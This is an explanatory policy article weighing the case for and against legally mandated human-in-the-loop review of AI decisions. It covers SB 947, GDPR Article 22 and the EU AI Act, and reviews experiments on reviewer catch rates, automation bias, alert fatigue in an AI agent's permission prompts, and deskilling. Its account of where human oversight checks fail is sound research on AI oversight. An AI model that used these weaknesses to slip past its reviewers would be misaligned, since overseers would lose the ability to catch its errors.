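# The case against mandatory human-in-the-loop rules for AI, and the replies to it

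## What human-in-the-loop rules require and what is argued against them

A human-in-the-loop rule legally requires a person to take part in, approve or be able to override an automated system's individual decisions or actions. Governments in Europe, Africa and the Americas have adopted such rules, which apply to private companies as well as public offices. Critics and supporters disagree about whether the law should require this, and much of the disagreement depends on exactly what a given rule requires the person to do.

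One of the newest human-in-the-loop rules is California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses" Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review, no other US state had required human oversight of this kind for employment decisions. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) that Newsom had vetoed a predecessor, SB 7, the year before.

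Under the enacted text, available in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system when it disciplines or dismisses an employee. Such a system is any computation derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation, assists or replaces human discretion, and materially affects people. The definition excludes spam filters, calculators and databases. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must also direct a person to corroborate the decision. If this reviewer (the person a rule places between a system's output and its effect) cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

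It is not entirely clear how much work this requires. The reviewer may use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews, but also the data that produced the output. A manager who checks a low productivity score against the activity logs behind it would seem to satisfy the wording, even if the logs are wrong. The definitions also do not explain "primarily". An employer who treats the score as one factor among several must not rely on it alone but does not have to corroborate it. The National Law Review's summary omits this threshold. The burden of proof narrows the gap somewhat, because once someone shows that the employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must demonstrate that it did not primarily rely on the output or that it complied with the Act.

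An employer who primarily relied on a system to make a decision must also tell the employee so in a separate written notice, state that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and name a human contact. The employee can ask for a description of their data that the system used. California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the Act, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Earlier drafts required a notice even when a system only assisted in a decision, covered the "deactivation" of workers, entitled workers to a copy of twelve months of their data, and let them sue for damages. Legislators cut or narrowed all of these provisions before passing the Act.

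### The forms such rules take

The best-known limit on sole reliance on automation is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. As adopted, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists the exceptions: the person expressly consents, the processing is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or contract must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 can therefore bring in a human either before the decision, so that it is not solely automated, or afterwards, at the person's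 request.

Article 22 sets no minimum for what the human must do beforehand. That leaves room for rubber-stamping, which is approval without an examination that could have changed the result. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its amended version addresses this gap. Under the British text in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

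Canada's federal government has gone further and reserved some decisions for people. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, quotes the government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making as it stood in 2021. For federal decisions likely to have a high or very high impact, "the final decision must be made by a human", so under that wording a system could only advise.

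The current text of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to build a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. They must also be able to reject or replace its output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

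Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that a human be present. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and so has a commercial interest, but the reading fits most of the wording. The exception is the rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Bauer's reading also points to a difficulty for regulators, who can check whether a company appointed and trained an overseer much more easily than whether that overseer would catch an error.

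None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and credit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Until then, the Act shows in detail what legislators think oversight should look like, but there is no record of how well its approach works.

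Some proposals require a person to be physically present. Bills in US state legislatures, for example, would require a trained operator aboard a driverless truck, even on trips where the truck needs no help. Such a rule is easy to enforce because an inspector can look in the cab, but an operator who is present may not be watching the road or able to take over in time.

A different kind of rule requires a person's approval before the system acts. This matters most for AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking many actions in sequence, such as running code or sending messages. An agent would have to stop before some or all of its actions, such as making a payment, and wait for approval. The two-person check on biometric matches already works this way, but it applies to one identification at a time. An agent may take hundreds of steps toward one goal, so a legislator would have to decide which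 steps need approval.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents that mandate or give official guidance on human oversight of public-sector algorithms, and sorted them by the principle each emphasizes. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions. These are all laws or bills, several modelled on the GDPR, and twelve expressly let the affected person request human intervention after the decision. Fourteen documents emphasize human discretion, meaning that the official sees the algorithm's recommendation but remains free to depart from it. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, a term meant to exclude rubber-stamping.

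The counts don't reliably show how common each approach is. Green found the documents through searches, academic literature and news stories, and ten of the fourteen in the discretion group concern either the risk scores that American courts use or a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, both of which he picked out as controversial. The survey is more useful for showing what policymakers have in mind. Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" in the seven documents that use the term, but he identified three recurring elements. The reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree with the system, understands how it works, and weighs all relevant information instead of relying on its recommendation.

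SB 947, which came four years after the survey, spans these groups. Like the GDPR, it restricts sole reliance, but it also adds a duty to corroborate, which moves towards requiring meaningful review. However, the Act applies the word "meaningful" to the description of data that an employee can request, and its only standard for the quality of the review is the word "corroborate".

### In the loop and on the loop

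People often use "human in the loop" for every arrangement described so far. In the narrower sense, a person is in the loop only if no decision takes effect until that person has acted on it. The Californian reviewer is in the loop whenever the duty to corroborate applies. A person on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself, and can intervene. The safety driver of a self-driving test car is on the loop, because the car keeps moving without anyone's approval.

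The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, uses a definition that covers both. In its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), human oversight means that at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Green defines it more narrowly, as human judgment at the moment when an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision, so his conclusions apply most directly to people in the loop.

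A person in the loop spends time on every case, including the great majority that may need no correction, and can slide into approving them unread. A person on the loop doesn't delay decisions, but may not be paying attention when they need to intervene. The EDPS cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Article 14 of the AI Act allows either arrangement because it requires only measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

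### Objections to the mandate and objections to oversight

Critics can oppose these laws without wanting automated systems to run unsupervised. A mandate requires human review in advance for a whole class of decisions, whether or not a reviewer improves a particular system's results. It is a prescriptive rule, meaning that it dictates the means. A critic may prefer a performance-based standard, which sets a required result and lets the regulated party choose how to achieve it. A company might still employ reviewers under such a standard because they help it achieve that result.

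Evidence that human reviewers do badly in some setting counts against a law that requires a reviewer there, but it does not by itself show that nobody should be watching. Green, for example, argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms. But he rejects simply abandoning human oversight. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm, show evidence that any human review they propose is effective, and win public approval before they adopt the algorithm. The EDPS supports human oversight but spends much of its paper on how it fails.

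Critics of mandates make four arguments. The argument from error is that a reviewer can make the final decisions worse. Whether this happens depends on the catch rate, which is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate, which is the share of the system's right outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones.

The argument from delay is that waiting for a person does harm, sometimes through deaths or financial losses, and that this harm increases with the speed of the system. In its analysis *SB 947* (2026), California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection granted that automated systems can make decisions with an efficiency and scale that vastly exceed human capabilities.

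Critics argue that a mandate may protect established firms from competition, because a large deployer can spread the cost of wages and paperwork for reviews over many more decisions than a small one can. SB 947 applies to employers of every size. In *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), CDF Labor Law advised them to inventory their tools, document each review, prepare notices and re-examine their vendor contracts.

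The remaining worry is that human sign-off may make an unsafe system look acceptable and remove the pressure to fix it. The EDPS similarly warns against treating oversight as a safety net that justifies deploying defective algorithms.

One of the defenders' two main replies appeals to answerability and contestability. Answerability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain and justify a decision and bear the consequences. Contestability is the ability of the person affected to challenge the decision and have it changed. A reviewer who is no more accurate than the machine might still support both, so the argument from error does not refute this reply.

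The other reply is that people who keep examining decisions stay able to notice kinds of failure that the system's designers and testers did not foresee, and to change course. The EDPS gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters missing, damaged or deliberately altered road markings. It argues that human judgment can deal with this, but only if the operator has enough time to react and the controls to step in.

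## When a human reviewer makes decisions less accurate

Critics who make the argument from error start from three claims about a typical mandate:

1. The system makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer would make alone.
2. The reviewer cannot reliably tell which of the system's outputs are wrong.
3. The law gives the reviewer the final say.

Critics of mandatory review conclude that if the reviewer is less accurate than the system, the final decisions will be too. This doesn't quite follow, because a reviewer who is worse overall can still improve the system's decisions by stepping in only when they are sure of an error. A reviewer who can't spot errors at all, and so approves everything, wastes time but doesn't make the decisions less accurate.

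### The break-even point

Let p be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. Without review, a share 1 − p of the decisions is right. The reviewer adds pc by correcting errors and takes away (1 − p)f by spoiling right outputs, so accuracy changes by

pc − (1 − p)f

and review helps only if f/c is smaller than p/(1 − p).

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong, and the reviewer catches half of the errors. That makes 100 corrections. The other 800 outputs were right, so the reviewer can spoil up to 100 of them, or 12.5%, before review does more harm than good. If the system gets only 10 decisions in 1,000 wrong, the same reviewer makes 5 corrections and can afford to spoil only 5 of the 990 right outputs, about 0.5%. A more vigilant reviewer has more room, but not much more once errors are rare:

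| Share of outputs that are wrong | Break-even false override rate if the reviewer catches 50% of errors | Break-even false override rate if the reviewer catches 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for human reviewers to improve its decisions. A review requirement that raises accuracy at first could lower it a few years later, even if the reviewers are just as good, because an improved system makes fewer errors for them to catch. The requirements in SB 947 and Article 22 of the GDPR don't depend on the system's error rate.

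The formula counts every error equally, although one missed tumour may matter more than many false alarms. It also uses averages, but a system that is wrong 1% of the time overall may be wrong 20% of the time on some recognisable type of case, where a reviewer has much more room to improve accuracy. A rule that sends only those cases to a person could therefore raise accuracy even if a rule covering every case would lower it.

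### People and AI together in experiments

Many experiments compare the accuracy of people alone, an AI system alone, and people who have seen the system's answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations so that studies with different scoring can be compared.

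On average, people and AI together did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people (g = −0.54), but it beat both when the people were better (g = +0.46). In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, roughly as they would under a mandate to review and approve.

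Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which the task changed but the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy stayed the same. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. When they classified pictures of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI's help 90%.

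The AI was wrong equally often on both tasks, so the break-even point was the same. Reviewers improved on the AI's accuracy only if their false override rate was below 37% of their catch rate. The bird group was well below that limit. It raised accuracy from 73% to 90%, which required correcting at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, or 63%. The hotel group's accuracy was four points below the AI's.

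Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the machine. They did not test this directly. If they are right, the critics' first two claims are connected, and reviewers would tend to lose the ability to pick out a system's errors at about the time the system becomes better at the task than they are.

The best figure for the other side comes from the same experiments, in which people with AI did much better than people working alone (g = +0.64). Which comparison matters for a mandate depends on what would happen without it. If an employer would otherwise let the software decide by itself, the right baseline is the AI alone, and the loss of 0.54 is the relevant figure wherever the AI does better than the person. But if a court would never let an algorithm jail anyone by itself, the realistic alternative is a judge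 with no algorithm, and a rule that allows the algorithm only if a judge decides could well improve accuracy. Critics who cite only the comparison with the better of the person and the AI are assuming that full automation is a realistic option.

The results also varied greatly, and an estimated 97.7% of that variation (the I² statistic) reflected real differences instead of chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that laboratory set-ups may not resemble the way organisations use AI. A participant who disagrees with the AI usually just gives a different answer, while a personnel manager who rejects a score may have to write down why. Having to do so would probably reduce both mistaken and correct overrides, and it's hard to say which would fall more.

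The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with people recruited online. The questions tested knowledge, factual accuracy, and the ability to read long documents and detect deception. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, while the majority answer among the people who saw each question was correct 49.9% of the time.

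The model was wrong and the people right in only 8.9% of cases. Since the model got 31.1% wrong, even a perfect method of choosing between the two answers would have corrected fewer than three in ten of its errors. The best method Xu and colleagues tried chose according to how confident each side was, and it was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the model alone. This was partly because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

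Participants also saw the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The improvement was 17.4 points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Participants therefore gained mainly by adopting the model's correct answers, which is useful to them but doesn't help them catch its errors. They were not specialists, though, and the laws discussed here are usually written with a trained person in mind.

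### Doctors

Medicine offers a better test of trained reviewers. In an early randomised trial using written patient cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional reference sources, although the model did well by itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes this trial and a later one that found a modest benefit.

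In one experiment, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and they included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% if not. That gap may be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if some doctors were following bad advice. The cases were deliberately difficult, the unassisted doctors had no reference books or websites, and one of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. The experiment also doesn't directly address the critics' question of whether doctors improve on the AI, because it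 mainly tests whether the AI helps doctors.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a catch rate. In the study, 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases each and randomly assigned to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Those who saw a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses were only 2.5 points more accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant.

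The format also greatly affected how radiologists handled bad advice. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, those with the step-by-step explanation repeated it 30.4% of the time. With the ranked list, they repeated its top diagnosis 63.3% of the time if the accompanying explanation was correct and 80.0% if that was wrong too. The catch rate was therefore at most about 70% in the first group and below 40% in the second, since a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may still replace it with another wrong one. These figures rest on very few cases. Out of 20 cases, GPT-4 got only four wrong when it explained itself step by step, and put a wrong diagnosis first in only seven when it gave a list. Still, two reviewers with the same training and the same legal duty may have very different catch rates because the AI's advice is presented differently.

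The most informative medical experiment for the error argument comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the patient's clinical history, and with and without predictions from CheXpert, an older and simpler kind of AI that classifies images. CheXpert used only the X-ray, but it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

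When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their own estimates moved 18.3% closer to the AI's but on average became no more accurate. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a very low probability of disease and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. Seeing the predictions also made them less accurate in cases where they would otherwise have been confident that nothing was wrong, and would have been right more often than not.

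Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. In simplified form, the radiologist's final belief that a disease is present, expressed as log-odds, is

b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment (b was smaller than d), which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. If a shadow on the lung worries a radiologist and also raises the AI's estimate, a radiologist who treats that estimate as independent confirmation counts the shadow twice.

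Yet the radiologists knew things that the AI did not. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4.0% closer to the correct answers. The AI alone scored 0.85 on AUC, a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own readings would have scored 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. This counts equally against having a radiologist check every AI reading and leaving every reading to the AI.

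The "correct answers" here were the averaged opinions of five experienced chest radiologists, because no definitive test exists for most of the conditions. A radiologist who correctly disagreed with the panel would therefore have counted as wrong. But the results held when Agarwal and colleagues defined the correct answers in other ways, such as by leaving out the ambiguous cases.

How much a reviewer adds should depend on how much of their information the system already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically for people who double-count shared evidence, as the radiologists did. If the overlap is small, a person who sees a weak AI's advice does better than either the person or the AI alone, though a strong enough AI does best by itself. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI's advice makes the person's decisions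 worse, and only a stronger AI is worth consulting. If the overlap is large, it is always best to have either the person or the AI decide alone.

This result is theoretical and assumes that people don't learn to use AI better while the AI improves. But it suggests a useful distinction between mandates that require reviewers to seek new information and those that don't. A manager who only checks a score against the logs behind it, as SB 947 seems to allow, has almost the same information as the system, while one who talks to the employee may learn that she was on sick leave.

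The system may also not be more accurate than the reviewer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites reviews that found serious flaws in studies comparing AI with clinicians, and evidence that most radiology algorithms lose at least some accuracy when researchers test them on data from elsewhere. It is an opinion article that argues for keeping clinicians in charge, but the evidence about new sites matters for the break-even calculation, because a developer's published accuracy does not settle whether a reviewer would help somewhere else. If a system is wrong 5% of the time at the hospital that developed it and 15% of the time at another, a reviewer who catches half of the errors can wrongly override up to 2.6% of the correct outputs at the first hospital, and up to 8.8% at the second, without making decisions less accurate.

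### Judges

In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and the judge may follow or override its recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines real decisions by bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where the risk scores were a simple sum of points for factors such as age and previous convictions.

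The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Comparing only how many released defendants got into trouble under each judge would have been misleading, because a lenient judge releases riskier people. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, for example, the study estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

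Comparing judges with an algorithm is difficult because nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if they had been free. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang addressed this by studying a court that assigned judges to defendants more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, so the people whom lenient judges released provide evidence about those whom strict judges detained. The method still requires some extrapolation, but several ways of extrapolating gave similar results. Without this step, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

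On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm show that a reviewer with the final say can improve on the system even where most reviewers can't, but a legislator would have trouble writing a rule that selects them. They were similar to the other judges in demographics, politics and years of experience, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The two groups differed most clearly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse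 judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant in one of their cases had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Requiring human decision-makers to have competence and training, as the AI Act does, would not by itself separate the two groups.

A good objection to measuring mistakes by arrests is that arrests depend partly on where the police patrol and whom they stop. If the algorithm learned from distorted arrest records and researchers test its predictions against similar records, a judge who corrects for the distortion will look inaccurate. Angelova and colleagues obtained similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on policing, and when they looked at racial groups separately, so biased arrests probably don't explain the whole result.

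Bail judges in this city are allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct. In sentencing, a judge can legitimately weigh other aims too, so a decision may be legally right even if it looks wrong by the algorithm's measure.

Judges' reasons for following or overriding a score may have little to do with its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that judges expect less blame for a mistake when the algorithm has backed them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and that they went back to normal afterward. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so judges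 can override much less often without getting noticeably better or worse results.

### Asking the person first

In nearly all of these studies, the person saw the AI's answer before giving a final one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

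Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets, which covered skin cancer, colonoscopies, fake videos, rearrest and other subjects and included more than 41,000 human judgments. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

Their data also allow estimates of the rates in the break-even formula. Averaged over the datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases, it was right and the person initially disagreed, and people switched to its answer in only 34% of those cases. In another 13%, it was wrong and the person initially disagreed, and people kept their own, correct answer in 80% of those cases.

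If people never change their minds when the AI agrees with them, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, this works out to a catch rate of about 45% and a false override rate of about 18%. At that catch rate, with an AI that is wrong 23% of the time, review would help only if the false override rate were below 13.5%. The reviewers were quite good at rejecting bad advice, but they also rejected too much good advice, so they ended up about 3.5 points less accurate than the AI alone.

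The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. The catch rate falls to about 27% and the false override rate to about 8%, which is almost exactly the break-even point. On these averages, the tree makes up for the accuracy that reviewers lose but is no more accurate than the AI alone. The tree narrowed the gap in datasets where advised people had done worse than the AI, and was more accurate still in those where they had already beaten it.

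This result is helpful to a legislator who wants a person involved anyway, because it suggests that the loss of accuracy comes partly from the order of the steps. SB 947 has the reviewer start from the system's output and look for support. An employer could instead ask a manager to assess the employee's file before seeing the score. The Act leaves unclear whether agreement between the manager's assessment and the score would count as corroboration, but such agreement would be better evidence than a manager's approval of a score they had already seen.

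The second person adds expense, because the tree needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues also assembled their trees afterwards from answers that people had given separately, so they did not observe how tie-breakers behave on the job, where they would know from being asked that someone had disagreed with the AI. The method still relies on people who can do the task. When the AI also gave explanations, the tree did worse than ordinary advice in three of 16 comparisons. All three involved spotting deceptive hotel reviews, a task that people working alone got right 51% of the time.

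## Why reviewers miss the machine's errors

Reviewers may miss errors because they trust the system too much, have stopped looking because it is so rarely wrong, have too little time, or have lost the skill needed to notice a mistake. A law that only requires a person to review each decision doesn't prevent any of these problems, and fixing one may not fix another.

### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong output, for example by rejecting a good applicant whom the software scored poorly. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The EDPS describes a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A driver who relies on the car to detect obstacles would get no prompt to brake. Rules that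 require people to check a system's outputs mostly target errors of commission. Requiring a doctor to confirm every tumour the software marks does nothing about the tumours it fails to mark.

Errors of commission are easy to produce in experiments. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

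University of Washington researchers asked people to pick three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled their race, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose once without AI and then with simulated recommendations, some of them biased. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports that they followed the biased ones 90% of the time. Because the qualified candidates were equal on paper, nothing in any one file contradicted the AI. A participant could have noticed the bias only by comparing the AI's picks across races.

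Frequent agreement with a system doesn't by itself prove automation bias. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision but often followed the rating, which the European Data Protection Supervisor calls a classic case of automation bias. But an officer who examined every file carefully would also often agree with a reasonably accurate tool. To tell careful agreement from deference, researchers need to know when the system's advice is bad.

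Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, created that situation at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and decide how much borrowed money to pay back. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. A "fair" version ignored both. The researchers then had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals choose one person from each of 12 pairs, as if hiring or lending. Some chose alone, while others saw recommendations from one of the two versions.

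Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the AI 55% of the time, whether they had the fair version or the discriminatory one. Someone choosing at random would have agreed with the AI half the time, so its influence was modest, but it still changed who lost out. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair version that preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory version they favoured men.

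The reviewers often overrode the AI, but no more often when it discriminated. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. By the break-even formula, reviewers who override right and wrong outputs at the same rate improve decisions only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

The reviewers in the experiment may have noticed the discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues told them that relying on the generic version could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much each characteristic, including gender, counted towards an applicant's grade. But the researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned more by following either version every time. In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants put their company's interests above their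 own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. Laws that rely on reviewers to prevent discrimination may have to change what employers reward, because training the reviewers to recognise it would not have been enough here.

### Rare errors and long sessions

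When a system is almost always right, reviewers who approve everything unread are almost always right too, and they may never hear about the errors they approved. Staying alert under these conditions is hard even for someone who wants to do the job well.

The AI developer Anthropic measured how alertness declines among people using Claude Code, its AI programming agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. In the experiment, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a normal permission request.

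Only 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have differed from the others in another way, such as working faster. Because every session contained exactly one dangerous command, the experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from that of tiredness or habit. To do that, Anthropic would have had to compare these sessions with others in which dangerous commands were common.

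### Workload

Reviewers may also have too many cases to examine. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. The participants had backgrounds in computer science and psychology, the subjects of the tests, and heard that university regulations required a human overseer.

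Many participants tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to grade badly. In these design workshops, Faas and colleagues studied how people experienced the work, so the results don't show how many errors each approach would catch. But they do point to a problem for legislators, because a law that requires a person to review every decision would forbid skipping the easy answers, which may be the best use of 20 minutes.

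### Loss of skill

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes another problem. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to step in when it fails. But without that routine work, people get out of practice, so they may be least able to take over when they are most needed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places her paper in a long line of research on aviation, nuclear power and industrial production that also bears on AI.

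Colonoscopy offers some evidence of this. Doctors who perform it look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The share in which doctors found an adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

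This was an observational study, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain the drop. The later group included more men, in whom doctors find adenomas more often, which makes the drop more striking. But Zhou points out that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, which can greatly affect how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also didn't fall significantly.

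Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill, so they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou mentions a separate study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when they used detection software.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline. They followed a single centre from 2021 to 2023, with the software installed in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients from rooms with and without it. In examinations without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand improved over time, and the others didn't change significantly. This study was longer and larger than the Polish one, but it was also observational and excluded examinations by novices, who have the most to learn from unaided practice.

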